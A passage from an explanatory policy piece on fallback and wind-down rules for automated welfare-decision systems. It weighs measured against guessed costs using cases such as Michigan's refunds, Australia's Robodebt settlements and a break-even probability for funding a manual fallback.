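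Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* covered backdating new claims and avoiding penalties. The hypothetical law needs rules on both. A late claim should count from the day the person first tried to apply, and nobody should lose money for missing a deadline because of the changeover.

A court could also end a power at an inconvenient time. South Africa's High Court found an automated system for vetting grant applications unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The wind-down steps should also apply after such a ruling, as far as the court allows.

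### What an agency could measure and what it would have to guess

| Figure | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|
| Cost of the fallback staff | Measured, from payroll and output |
| Error rates | Measured, by re-deciding random samples |
| Harm from each error | Partly measured; hardship is mostly a guess |
| Lapse cost with the fallback | Partly measured, by running one region without the system for two weeks |
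| Lapse cost without the fallback | Mostly a guess |
| Chance that the system proves unfit | A guess |

Agencies record waiting times but cannot easily predict them from staffing. From 2019 to 2023, the US disability offices lost 11 percent of their experienced examiners while average processing time rose 81 percent, from 121 to 219 days. The pandemic and harder cases probably contributed. By fiscal 2026, the average was 40 days below its 2024 level, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). A queueing model, like the one for food-benefit services in *Due Process on Hold* (2026), could improve these predictions.

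The harm from keeping an unfit system could be far above or below 100 million. Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million after its review and later agreed to a $20 million settlement (State of Michigan (2022)). Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, was much more expensive. In June 2026 a court approved A$475 million in further compensation (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*), on top of A$112 million in earlier payments and A$1.76 billion in forgiven debts (The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*). The scheme stopped in 2019, but individually assessed payments won't start until mid-2028, so a legislature voting after three years would not have known the final cost.

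The 10 percent chance is the least reliable number. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated government systems that officials had paused, canceled or banned in advance, 12 of them in welfare and benefits. Officials stopped 31 of the 61 after they came into use. But governments keep no full registers of such systems, so nobody knows how many there were. The rate is 10 percent if the 31 came from 310 systems in use, but only 1 percent if they came from 3,100, in which case the fallback would be worth only 700,000. Officials may also have canceled some systems that worked and kept others that did not.

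Legislators who cannot agree on the probability that the system will prove unfit can calculate how high it must be to justify paying for the fallback. The fallback costs 6 million and saves 70 million if the system proves unfit, so it is worth buying if they think the probability is above about 8.6 percent.
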